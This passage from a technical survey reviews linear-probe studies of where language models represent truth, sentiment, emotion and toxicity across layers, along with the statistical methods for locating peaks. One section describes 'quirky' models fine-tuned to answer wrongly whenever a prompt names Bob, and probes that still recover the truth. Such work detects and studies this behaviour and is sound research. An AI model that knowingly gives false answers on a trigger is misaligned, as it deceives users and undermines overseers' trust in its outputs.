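Bürger and colleagues also found that representing truth takes a two-dimensional subspace, because the direction that separates true from false changes when a statement contains a negation. Vicidomini repeated this on Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to affirmative statements scored an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so it almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. A direction fitted to both kinds reached 0.954 on the negated statements. Most truth profiles are based only on affirmative sentences, so they don't show how readable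 truth is in negated ones.

How accurately probes can read truth at each layer depends on the dataset, even within the same models. Jin and colleagues probed nine models from the Gemma, LLaMA-2 and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and 18 to 40 layers. On statements about cities, accuracy rose sharply to nearly perfect. On CommonClaim, a set of general claims, it was stable from the early layers. On CounterFact, it rose more slowly, needed deeper layers and ended lower than on many of the other datasets.

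Jin and colleagues conclude that more complex concepts need deeper layers. That may be right, but one of their criteria for calling a dataset easy is that probes do well on it at an early or middle layer, which weakens the case. They also measure difficulty independently, using the average accuracy of three chat models asked the questions directly. By that measure CommonClaim (65%) is harder than CounterFact (71%), yet its probe accuracy levels off at an earlier layer. An early plateau can mean only that the probe reaches its best accuracy early, even if that accuracy is low.

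Facts that a model reads in its prompt may become most readable in later layers than facts it learned in pretraining. *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?* (2024) gave models passages that contradicted or added to what they had learned in pretraining, and measured how much a probe could extract at each layer. The probe extracted more from the upper layers. In the lower layers, the new knowledge was mainly in the tokens that name the relevant people or things, and it spread to other tokens in higher layers. The layer where a concept is most readable therefore depends on the token as well as the concept.

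### Sentiment, emotion and toxicity

*LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) probed Llama models for sentiment, comparing layers, model sizes and ways of combining tokens. The middle layers were the most informative for telling positive from negative sentiment, and probing them beat asking the model directly by up to 14%. The last token was not consistently the best to probe, so measuring only that token can understate how readable sentiment is at each layer, and perhaps misplace the layer where it peaks.

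Jin and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern. On film reviews, short review sentences, sarcasm and hate speech, accuracy rose in the first layers and levelled off in the middle ones, though for hate speech it was nearly stable from the start, at up to about 80%. Insults and slurs are single words, so a keyword detector would also plateau early.

A single direction may not fully capture sentiment, just as it may not fully capture truth when statements are negated. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Tigges and colleagues found a single sentiment direction and showed by intervention that models use it, but argues that one direction may not capture everything. It pairs positive and negative descriptions of the same event and tests whether the difference between their representations changes with how the language is used. If it does, a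 difference-in-means probe, which uses only one direction, would understate how readable sentiment is at any layer where usage matters.

Emotion is a finer-grained version of sentiment. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) used short accounts of events whose writers had reported one of 13 emotions. In Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy levelled off by layer 10 of 16. It also levelled off around the middle layers in nine other models, with up to about 14 billion parameters.

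The flat stretch after layer 10 is less informative than it looks. Tak and colleagues asked each model to name the emotion as its next token, and kept only the examples where the model's answer matched the writer's. On those examples, the rows of the unembedding matrix for the 13 emotion words already form a perfect linear classifier at the last layer, so the curve would not be expected to fall at the end, whatever happened in the layers between. The timing of the rise is better evidence, and an intervention supports it. Copying the last token's activations from one account into another changed the model's answer to the first account's emotion with a high success rate from about layer 10 onward, and had no effect in the early layers.

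*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* selects the layer where the average probe score of positive examples rises most steeply, among layers whose accuracy is close to the best. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, this puts sentiment much later, at layer 21, with truth at layer 14 and toxicity at layer 22. A score can rise because the activations get longer, without the classes becoming any easier to separate, so the steepest rise need not mark where a concept becomes accessible. Toxicity, for example, was linearly readable from the early layers.

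The steepest rise and the best layer can be several layers apart. In Gemma-2-2B, Vicidomini's truth probe did best at layer 12, two layers before the steepest rise. In Llama-3.2-1B, the steepest rise for truth came at layer 1, where accuracy was 55%, while Vicidomini's logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.83 at layer 8. The datasets differ, but hardly enough to explain that gap. It would therefore be wrong to cite layer 1 as the layer where a 1-billion-parameter model represents truth.

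Diffusion language models start from masked or corrupted text and fill in all positions over many steps, so an activation depends on how much of the text is still missing as well as on the layer. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, tracked model features associated with topic and sentiment across these steps. In the 124-million-parameter MDLM, the topic features completed half of their total rise in the first 2% of the steps, and the sentiment features in the first 23%. In the 7-billion-parameter DREAM, the whole rise came in the last quarter of the process. The study measured features rather than linear probes, but a diffusion model's layer profile may also look quite different at different masking rates, so a report of one has to state the rate.

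### Curves that keep rising

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B and probed the activation just before each answer. The probes had to predict, among other things, whether the answer would be correct, and whether an unsuccessful answer would be a refusal or a confident mistake. They predicted correctness best at layer 18 of 28, while their accuracy at telling refusals from mistakes rose all the way to the last layer.

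This second curve makes sense because the model's refusals tend to open with stock phrases such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the last activation is one linear step from the next-token scores. If the first word of a refusal is distinctive, a linear probe at the last layer should easily detect it. The probe beat the best classifier based on the question's text by 7.4 percentage points, so it was not just detecting the kind of question that the model refuses.

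The same reasoning explains why *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) finds "linear accessibility" only in later layers, which looks like the strongest evidence against the middle layers. In Gemma-2-2B, it is zero up to layer 15, emerges sharply between layers 18 and 24, and peaks at layer 23 or 24 of 26 in four of five families of concepts. But the term has a different meaning there, because the scores come from the *logit lens* instead of a trained probe. The logit lens applies the model's own unembedding to an earlier layer's activation and checks whether the right answer ranks first. This tests whether the activation is already in the form that the output step uses, so a concept can be linearly readable along another direction and still score zero.

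The paper also reports results from a small neural network trained on each layer. For continuing a sequence, the network reached 0.91 at layer 5, where the logit lens found nothing, and the paper calls the concept nonlinearly accessible there. But unlike the lens, the network was both nonlinear and trained on examples, so a linear probe trained on the same examples might also have done well at layer 5. The late peak shows when an answer becomes ready for output, but it has little bearing on linear accessibility as this report defines it.

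The late peaks in GPT-2 models are harder to explain away. Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, averaged activations over each prompt and trained probes to distinguish three kinds of task: sentiment, arithmetic and factual questions. In GPT-2, accuracy rose steadily with depth. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, it rose sharply in the second half and came close to 90% in the final layers. They describe DistilGPT2 as peaking in the middle, at layers 5 and 6, but it has only six layers, so that peak is also at the end.

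Here the label describes the text, so the argument about upcoming output doesn't apply directly, although a model needs different activations before producing a number than before producing "positive". The measurements are also rough. When Raja and Vats probed only the final layer in a separate run, GPT-2 Medium scored 73%, about 15 points below its layer-by-layer curve, and the smaller DistilGPT2 (67%) beat GPT-2 (60%). Differences that large suggest the probes used few examples. The rising curves are still an exception, but they measure how readable the type of task is, so they don't show where GPT-2 represents positive and negative sentiment.

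### Peak or plateau

Calling a curve's highest point a peak implies that the layers on both sides are worse. Every curve has a highest point, so finding one is not enough evidence for that claim.

Kazei fitted each probe with five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the questions serves once as the test set, and listed the range of layers whose accuracy came within one standard deviation of the best. For correctness, the best layer is 18 and the range is 10 to 28. For distinguishing refusals from mistakes, the best layer is 28 and the range is 16 to 28. The two ranges overlap from layer 16 to the last layer, 28, so these data don't establish that one concept peaks in the middle and the other at the last layer. Only one of the six targets Kazei probed, whether the question concerns something after the model's training cutoff, has a range that stops before the last layer. Its best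 layer is 13 and its range is 10 to 20.

The curve for correctness on 153 obscure questions is the least informative. It is highest at layer 7, but the range for that high point runs from layer 1 to layer 28, and Kazei rightly draws no conclusion from it. On this evidence the curve has no peak. The probe also did 2.5 points worse than a classifier that saw only the question, so what the curve shows may not come from the model's knowledge at all.

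Much of the noise is simply sample size. With n test examples, an accuracy of a has a standard error of about

√(a(1 − a) / n)

With an accuracy of 82.4% and roughly 157 questions per fold, sampling alone would produce a spread of 3.0 points between folds, almost exactly the 3.1 points Kazei observed.

The standard deviation between folds measures how much a single fold's accuracy varies, but the plotted accuracy is the mean of five folds. A *one-standard-error range* uses the standard deviation divided by √5, which is 1.4 points instead of 3.1. This range is a little too narrow, because the folds share training data and their results aren't fully independent.

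Either range ignores a useful fact, which is that all layers face the same test questions. Suppose two layers had these accuracies:

| Fold | Layer 18 | Layer 28 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 84% | 2 |
| 2 | 80% | 78% | 2 |
| 3 | 84% | 83% | 1 |
| 4 | 78% | 76% | 2 |
| 5 | 84% | 81% | 3 |
| Mean | 82.4% | 80.4% | 2.0 |

Layer 18 scores higher than layer 28 in every fold. The differences have a standard deviation of only 0.7 points and a standard error of 0.3, so the two-point drop is probably real. The drop is smaller than layer 18's standard deviation of 3.3 points, but that figure includes variation from some folds being harder than others, which comparing layers within a fold cancels out. A wide range like Kazei's therefore leaves a peak unproven, though a paired comparison on the same data might still find one.

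Picking the best layer also inflates its score. Suppose 28 layers all had a true accuracy of 80%, and each measurement had a standard error of 1.4 points. If the errors were independent, the best layer would look about 2.8 points better than it is. Neighbouring layers share most of their activations, so their errors are strongly correlated and the inflation is smaller. If the 28 layers behaved like five independent ones, the inflation would be about 1.6 points, which is more than half of the 2.4-point lead that Kazei's correctness probe has over the best text classifier. The text classifier's score is also slightly inflated, because it was the best of four.

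The shuffled-label control can take care of this if it includes the choice of layer. Vicidomini swapped "true" and "false" in randomly chosen pairs, reran the test on all 29 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B (counting the embeddings) and recorded the best AUROC. With 45 pairs, the best layer averaged 0.588 over 200 such runs, although no layer had anything real to find, and 5% of the runs exceeded 0.664. Comparing a best layer with 0.5 would therefore have been too generous. The real best was 0.938, and none of the 200 runs reached it. The estimated probability of such a result by chance is

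p = (1 + number of shuffled runs that match or beat the real one) / (1 + number of shuffled runs) = 1/201 ≈ 0.005

This test checks whether any layer carries the concept. A small p-value doesn't show that layer 16 is better than layer 12, though papers sometimes treat it as if it does.

To locate a peak, the experimenter can use a *bootstrap*, which means drawing pairs at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, rerunning the whole profile, noting the best layer, and repeating this a few hundred times. All copies of a pair must stay on the same side of the split. If the best layer falls between 14 and 18 in nine out of ten runs, the curve has a peak there. If the best layers scatter from 10 to 28, the curve has a plateau and is accurately described as levelling off by layer 10. To test for a late decline, the experimenter can choose the best layer on half of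 the data and compare it with the last layer on the other half, example by example. Using separate halves prevents a lucky score in the first half from inflating the difference.

### The profiles side by side

| Concept | Model and number of layers | Data | Best layer | Relative depth | Height | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 14 models, 16–36 | CounterFact, 250 pairs | 8–20 | 0.36–0.63 | AUROC 0.64–0.90 | Vicidomini |
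| Truth | Llama-3-8B, 32 | Simple statements | 12 | 0.38 | 94% | Keller and Eisenmann, on Bürger and colleagues |
| Truth | Gemma-2-2B, 26 | Cities, translations, other facts | 14 (steepest rise) | 0.54 | 88% | *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* |
| Sentiment | Gemma-2-2B, 26 | Film reviews | 21 (steepest rise) | 0.81 | 80% | *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* |
| Toxicity | Gemma-2-2B, 26 | Toxic sentences and neutral rewrites | 22 (steepest rise) | 0.85 | 90% | *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* |
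| Emotion | Llama 3.2 1B, 16 | Accounts of events, 13 emotions | Level by 10 | 0.63 | Not comparable (model's own correct answers only) | Tak and colleagues |
| Question is past the cutoff | Qwen3-1.7B, 28 | 784 questions | 13 (range 10–20) | 0.46 | 98% | Kazei |
| Answer will be correct | Qwen3-1.7B, 28 | 784 questions | 18 (range 10–28) | 0.64 | 82% | Kazei |
| Refusal or mistake | Qwen3-1.7B, 28 | 549 questions | 28 (range 16–28) | 1.00 | 89% | Kazei |
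| Correct, obscure questions | Qwen3-1.7B, 28 | 153 questions | None (range 1–28) | None | 81% | Kazei |
| Type of task | GPT-2 Medium, 24 | Synthetic prompts | Final layers | Near 1 | Almost 90% | Raja and Vats |

Heights without a measure are accuracies, and they are not comparable between rows, since the datasets differ and so do the chance levels.

The strongest conclusion these profiles support is that, in transformers that predict the next token and have up to about 14 billion parameters, a linear probe for the truth of a short statement usually gets close to its best score between a third and two-thirds of the way through the network. Sentiment and emotion probably follow the same pattern, but there is less evidence for them. It is safer to say that these concepts become readable by the middle layers than that they are most readable there, because few studies have tested whether the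 later layers are really worse. Where they are worse, the reason may be how those layers prepare the output. Labels that describe the model's own next words tend to stay readable to the end or keep improving, so if a study mixes them with properties of the text, the profile it finds will depend on which labels it chose.

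## Why readability can fall in the last layers

A layer can change how it represents a concept without making the concept harder to read. Suppose a layer rotates every activation x into Rx. A probe with the rotated weights Rw gives each example the same score, because (Rw)·(Rx) = w·x. Rotation also keeps the weight vector the same length, so the L2 penalty in logistic regression doesn't change. A probe trained on an earlier layer would fail, but a layer profile uses a new probe at every layer.

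A new probe does worse only if the layer has changed the concept more drastically. The layer may have cancelled the concept, so that the classes overlap, or turned it into a pattern in which no flat surface can separate the classes. It may also have shrunk the concept relative to everything else in the activation. The concept is then still linearly readable in principle, and a lighter penalty or more training examples could restore the score.

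### Preparing the next token

The usual explanation for the fall in readability is that the last layers prepare the next-token prediction and drop information it doesn't need. Similar words may follow "Paris is in France." and "Paris is in Peru.", so the difference between the two sentences may be of little use for that prediction.

Training probably puts only weak pressure on the model to drop such a difference, though. A vocabulary usually has many more tokens than an activation has entries, so any difference that remains after the final rescaling normally changes some next-token scores. Training discourages this only if the predictions get worse, and small changes to the scores of very unlikely tokens barely affect the loss.

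The broadest evidence for a late decline comes from Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*. They used each layer's activations to represent texts and scored these representations on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, including classification, clustering and reranking. Their models included Pythia and Llama 3, which predict the next token, and BERT, which reads in both directions and fills in masked words. They also tested Mamba, which replaces attention with a running state, and LLM2Vec, which adapts next-token models to read in both directions. On nearly every task, some middle layer beat the last one. The average advantage ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle of the network.

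Skean and colleagues suggest that middle layers strike a balance between keeping useful information and discarding noise. Their measure of *compression* is an entropy. If the rows of Z are the activations of a prompt's tokens,

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ = λᵢ / Σ λⱼ

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ, and each share pᵢ is the fraction of the activations' total squared length that lies along one direction. Four equal shares give e^entropy = 4, so the activations effectively occupy four directions. Shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 1.2, so the activations effectively occupy little more than one direction.

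Their main measure of *geometry* is curvature, the average angle between one step and the next along the path from token to token:

curvature = average of arccos(vₖ₊₁·vₖ / ‖vₖ₊₁‖‖vₖ‖), where vₖ = zₖ₊₁ − zₖ

Here zₖ is the activation of token k, and a straight path has zero curvature. Measures of *invariance* test whether two copies of a prompt, each with random typos, stay close together. InfoNCE is a loss that is low when each copy is closer to its twin than to copies of other prompts. LiDAR compares the spread between prompts with the spread between copies of the same prompt. DiME uses entropy to compare the real pairs with random pairings.

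In Pythia-410M, all these measures were strongly related to task scores across layers. But this is only one model with 24 layers, and many quantities that change smoothly with depth would show some relation to those scores.

The compression explanation fits less well across architectures. Entropy dips sharply in Pythia's middle layers, stays high in BERT and is fairly flat in Mamba, yet all three models score better in their middle layers than in their last ones. Entropy is also a poor guide to what a linear probe can read. Multiplying one entry of every activation by 100 would usually lower the entropy, but a lightly penalized probe would score about the same.

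The late decline is much smaller when the test uses only trained linear probes. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran logistic regression on nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. Probes at 60% depth were about half a point more accurate on average than probes at the last layer, but in the smallest Llama model they were 1.1 points less accurate. Skean and colleagues may have found larger gaps because their tests included clustering and reranking, which typically compare activations by distance, without trained weights that could correct for a few oversized directions.

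Differences in the size of activations may explain part of the remaining decline. Odonnat and colleagues also probed the rescaled activations that each layer passes to its feed-forward step. Probes on these activations at 60% depth scored 2.4 points higher on average than probes on the last layer's output, and they outperformed probes on the ordinary activations throughout the network. Each probe's input is an average over all tokens, and rescaling each token first stops a few very large activations from dominating that average.

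Two other papers are relevant to the next-token explanation, though neither uses probes for a labelled concept. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) supports it. Middle layers best matched recorded brain activity, and as models got better at prediction, the layers that best describe the input moved further from those that best predict the next token. If that holds for concepts such as truth, probing only the last layer would underestimate readability most in the better models.

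Preparing the next token doesn't always erase meaning, as *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) shows. The paper measures how closely a language model's activations match those of an image model. Middle layers matched best on prompt tokens, but late layers also matched well on tokens the model had generated itself.

### What attention adds and feed-forward steps overwrite

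The residual stream is a sum, so an experimenter can separate what attention adds at each layer from what the feed-forward step adds. Vicidomini did this in 14 small models, using the direction along which paired true and false sentences differ most. At the best layer of every model, a direction fitted to attention's output separated true from false sentences better than one fitted to the feed-forward output. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AUROC was 0.85 for attention and 0.73 for the feed-forward step.

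One layer after the peak, the feed-forward output began to push true sentences towards the false side in 13 of the 14 models. Vicidomini suspected that the direction used for measurement caused this reversal, and refitted that direction at other layers. The reversal then moved too, usually appearing one layer after the layer used for the fit. The direction had been fitted to activations that already included that layer's feed-forward output, so it was biased towards that output. With a direction fitted just before the feed-forward step, attention pushed towards truth and the feed-forward output pushed away from it in most of the models tested.

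Vicidomini then set the output of one kind of step to zero over the three layers after the peak, and refitted the direction at the end of those layers. These are the AUROCs for six of the nine models:

| Model | Before the three layers | After them | After, without feed-forward | After, without attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
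| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Granite-1B | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Granite-3B | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

In all nine models, truth was more readable without the feed-forward output than in the intact model, by 0.05 to 0.21. Without attention, it was about as readable as in the intact model, or less readable.

The loss of readability does not follow parameter count. The larger Llama and Qwen models lose less over the three layers than the smaller ones, but the larger Granite model loses more. Vicidomini had earlier attributed the opposing effects of attention and feed-forward steps to scale, based on four models, but withdrew this claim when ten models showed no ordering by size. With 250 pairs, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.022, which Vicidomini considers too large to settle the question.

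Feed-forward steps seem to erase little information about truth directly. Removing only the part of their output that lies along the truth direction raised the AUROC in 17 of 18 trials, by an average of 0.014 per layer, while removing a random direction made no difference. The direct erasure is therefore real but too small to explain most of the decline. Removing the rest of the feed-forward output at the layer after the peak lowered the AUROC at later layers by 0.02 to 0.03 in three of the six models, so later layers evidently use some of that output.

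Much of the remaining decline may come from relying on a single direction. The refitted direction follows whatever differs most between the two sentences in a pair, and feed-forward steps may add large differences unrelated to truth. Logistic regression could ignore those differences. The experiment shows that one direction becomes less informative after the peak, but linear accessibility may fall by much less.

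### Unfamiliar data

Skean and colleagues attribute the middle-layer advantage to next-token training, partly based on a comparison of image models. AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, did best in its middle layers, while four image models trained in other ways improved all the way to the last layer. BERT fits this explanation poorly, because its middle layers also do better even though it isn't trained to predict the next token.

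In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection, that the image comparison used only ImageNet, which the models had already seen in pretraining. They attribute the drop in late layers to *distribution shift*, a difference between the pretraining data and the probe's data. They probed an 86-million-parameter image transformer on 11 other datasets, and its late layers did progressively worse from photographs of flowers to images with added speckle noise. After they fine-tuned the model on each dataset, the last layer did best.

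The fine-tuning result is weaker evidence than it looks, because fine-tuning trains the last layers to output the same labels that the probe predicts. The last layer should therefore do best regardless of what caused the earlier decline. The study also did not measure shift directly. It ordered the datasets by accuracy after fine-tuning, which depends on difficulty as well as unfamiliarity.

In a more controlled test from their later study, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues trained probes on clean images and tested them on corrupted versions. The best layer moved earlier as the corruption got worse. This is good evidence that middle layers are more robust to corruption, though here the probe's own training and test data also differ. Across 18 image datasets, they found a correlation of 0.87 between a dataset's difficulty and the gain from probing at the best place. But they define difficulty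 as the probe's error at the last layer, so harder datasets have more room for improvement.

They did not vary the shift in their language experiments. If the explanation holds for text, the late decline should grow as the text becomes less like the pretraining data, with the concept and labels held fixed. An experimenter could test this by probing the same film reviews in their original form, with typos, and in a language that is rare in the training data. The model's pretraining data would need to be public, so that the experimenter could measure how unusual each version was without relying on probe scores. Continuing next-token training on the reviews, without sentiment labels, should also move the best layer later if the explanation is right. Both explanations could be true, but if only the next-token explanation is, the decline should depend mainly on whether sentiment helps to predict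 the words that follow.

### How a truth direction can arise

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way next-token training could indirectly reward a model for representing truth. If true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, a model that recognizes one false statement can better predict the next.

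They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the events were labelled certainly false, and two events from the same article both had that label about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak support, because the label means that an event didn't happen, and a true sentence can report that a merger did not go ahead.

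Their toy model learns from sequences of two subjects and two answers, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability ρ, both answers are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorized the facts can check the first answer to find out whether to trust its memory for the second. When there are many possible answers, this check reduces the average loss by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

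bits per sequence. That is 1 bit if half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits if 99% are.

The check asks whether two things match, and a linear probe can't read a match directly, as in the earlier example with the rule "true if the two entries are equal". The toy model, a transformer with one layer, makes the result linear by first cancelling and then rescaling. Attention averages a message from the subject and a message from the answer. In simplified form, the messages are:

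- from France: (output vector for Paris) − (input vector for France)
- from Paris: (input vector for France) − (output vector for Paris)

For a true pair, the two messages cancel. If the answer is Tokyo, its message contains the vectors for Japan and Tokyo instead, so all four vectors are left over.

Layer normalization then divides the activation by its length. If the rest of the activation consists of two entries equal to 1, one for the token's identity and one for its position, the length after a true pair is √2 ≈ 1.41. After a false pair, averaging leaves four extra entries of size ½, and the length is √(2 + 4 × ¼) = √3 ≈ 1.73. Dividing by the length turns the position entry into 0.71 for true pairs and 0.58 for false ones, so a linear probe can separate them with a cut-off between the two values. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalization, no linear probe on the first answer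 could separate the classes in this model. The rescaling also makes the model more confident about the second answer after a true pair.

A one-layer model with all its parts trained, on data with 512 subjects and 99% true sequences, learned in two phases. It memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches, and at that stage it confidently predicted the correct second answer even after a false pair. Truth abruptly became linearly readable at around 7,500 batches, and at roughly the same time the model became less confident after false pairs. Making false sequences rarer delayed the second phase. Small transformers with two to nine layers, trained on pairs of CounterFact sentences that were both true or both false, went through the same phases.

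Ravfogel and colleagues then tested Llama-3-8B on statements about which languages people speak. Putting two false statements before the sentence, instead of two true ones, cut the probability of the correct answer by a factor of 4.55. Adding the difference between the average true and average false activations at layer 11 tended to raise the probability again, even after false statements, which is good evidence that the model uses this direction. Readability showed little sign of falling in the last layers. Layer 11 did best, but a linear classifier exceeded 95% accuracy at all the middle and last layers.

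This evidence doesn't show that large models compute truth the way the toy model does. In Pythia-6.9B, Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalization creates the separation. Truth became readable gradually over many layers, and the two phases overlapped during pretraining.

The toy model suggests that a late decline is most likely at positions where the model is not about to use the information. When attention was trainable, truth was much more readable at the second subject, just before the model had to use it, than at the first answer. The readability of truth might therefore fall in the last layers when measured at the full stop of an isolated statement, but stay high when measured just before the next fact in a longer text. Probing both positions in the same model would be an easy way to test this.

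## Choosing which layer to read

A layer profile has one score per layer, but comparing models usually requires one score per model. The best layer to take that score from depends on what the score is for. Burns and colleagues wanted an estimate of salience, which could be faithful in three senses. It is *robust* if the probe keeps tracking the concept when conditions change, such as when statements contain "not" or the prompt includes an instruction to lie. It is *causal* if the direction the probe finds affects the model's output. It is *predictive* if models with higher scores go on to learn more when they train on the concept.

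The best layer can differ between these senses. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained truth probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" in Llama-3.1-8B. On similar sentences, the probes were almost perfect from layer 4 of 32. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they ranked false sentences above true ones, while probes from the middle layers got both kinds right. Vicidomini found a similar reversal on negated sentences with a direction fitted only to affirmative statements. An ordinary layer profile, which tests probes on sentences like those they were trained on, would show hardly any difference between layer 6 and the middle layers, though only the middle layers are robust to negation.

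A direction can also be easy to read at a layer where it has no effect. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, studied emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that takes in text, sound and images. Their probes did best at the last layer, but adding the direction for joy there changed the model's writing no more than adding a random direction did.

The most predictive layer probably depends on how the student is trained. If training only fits a new linear classifier to the last layer of a frozen model, only that layer's activations can matter. If training adjusts every weight, later layers can learn to preserve a concept that a linear probe reads well at layer 15 but poorly at the last layer, so a middle layer might predict the student's performance better. Testing this requires trained students as well as probe scores.

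### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

The best-known experiment on robustness uses models made to answer some prompts incorrectly. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, assembled 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, each with both correct labels and labels that followed a systematic mistake. For addition, the mistaken rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it accepts 12 + 13 = 35 and rejects 12 + 13 = 25. For sentiment questions about product reviews, it labels a review positive if the text contains any of 2,000 positive words.

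Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of the 12 sets separately, producing 96 "quirky" models. Prompts containing the name Alice had correct labels and prompts containing Bob had mistaken ones, so the models learned to answer correctly for Alice and wrongly for Bob.

They then trained linear probes at every layer, using only Alice's prompts. In those prompts the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to detect either. In Bob's prompts the two can differ. On questions where they do, an AUROC of 1 means that the probe tracks the correct answers, and 0 means that it tracks Bob's mistaken ones.

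Early layers gave little signal. Probes from the middle layers usually kept following the truth in Bob's prompts, while probes from later layers were less predictable and sometimes followed the false output.

Mallen and colleagues summarized their results by adapting PGR to probes, using AUROC instead of accuracy. The floor, which replaces the supervisor's score, is the AUROC of a last-layer probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts. The ceiling is the AUROC of a last-layer probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The best of seven methods was logistic regression on contrast pairs, which appends each possible answer to the prompt and gives the probe both activations. It recovered 89% of the gap. A harder test trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was then 0.53, the ceiling 0.87 and the best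 probe 0.79, which is 75% of the gap when calculated from unrounded scores. Logistic regression on the last token of the prompt recovered 81% of the gap in the first test and 68% in the harder one.

The truth was almost as linearly accessible in the late layers on Bob's prompts as on Alice's. When Mallen and colleagues trained a last-layer probe on correct labels in Bob's prompts, it reached an AUROC of 0.862 on hard questions, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. The likely problem is that both the truth and the upcoming answer are readable in late layers, so a probe trained on Alice's prompts could learn either one. A layer profile measured on Alice's prompts alone would not reveal this.

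Some of the results behind the averages are very noisy. On questions about capital cities, the floor and ceiling were so close that one method "recovered" −843% of the gap, so Mallen and colleagues averaged the AUROCs before computing the share. The models also learned to make errors in response to a keyword, through a light form of fine-tuning that trains few new weights. With full fine-tuning, plain logistic regression fell from 68% to 63% on the harder test. A model that picks up errors over a whole pretraining run may retain less of the truth.

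The result extends beyond transformers. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) repeated the experiment on 11 of the tasks with Mamba and a transformer trained on the same data. In both models, probes trained on Alice's prompts still predicted the correct answers on Bob's.

### The Earliest Informative Layer

Mallen and colleagues wanted a rule that avoids the late layers without needing any of Bob's prompts. Their *Earliest Informative Layer* is the first layer l for which

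AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC − 0.5)

The AUROCs come from validation examples of the same kind as the training examples. If no layer qualifies, the rule selects the middle layer. But the best layer qualifies unless every layer scores below 0.5, so this should almost never happen.

Suppose a 24-layer model had this profile, with some layers left out:

| Layer | 4 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
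|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.610 | 0.820 | 0.925 | 0.930 | 0.935 | 0.940 | 0.950 | 0.945 | 0.935 |

The best AUROC, 0.95 at layer 16, is 0.45 above chance. Adding 95% of that margin to chance (0.5) gives a threshold of 0.9275, and layer 12 is the first to reach it.

The choice is sensitive to noise. If a different sample had raised layer 16's score to 0.96, the threshold would have been 0.937 and the rule would have chosen layer 14. The tolerance is tiny for weak concepts. When the best AUROC is 0.60, a layer must come within 0.005 of it to qualify, which is much less than the sampling error in a test the size of Vicidomini's. The rule then hardly differs from picking the layer with the highest score.

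### Five policies

| Policy | What it assumes | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | The concept is still readable just before the output | Late layers weaken the concept, or the probe follows the upcoming answer | The score drops on prompts where the model answers wrongly |
| Best validation layer | Validation examples resemble the ones the probe will face | Several layers nearly tie, or the validation set has the same shortcuts as the training set | Different folds pick different layers, or the score collapses on new constructions |
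| Earliest informative layer | The first layer with a good score is also a robust one | A surface cue separates the classes within a few layers | The chosen layer is very early, and its AUROC on reworded examples is near or below 0.5 |
| Fixed relative depth | A concept emerges at the same relative depth in every model | One concept or model needs more layers than another | The profile is still rising steeply at the chosen layer |
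| All layers together | Layers hold complementary information, and there are enough examples to combine them | The probe overfits, or relies on late layers that follow the output | Training scores far exceed test scores, or leaving out the late layers improves transfer |

On familiar data, it may matter very little whether a probe reads a middle layer or the last one. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports probes that predict whether a request needs an external tool. In six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, the AUROCs of the middle and last layers differed by less than 0.03, and the last layer scored higher in two of the six. Burns and colleagues' use of the last layer is therefore not obviously a mistake. The results from the quirky models are a better reason for caution, because the difference between layers appeared there only when the prompts changed.

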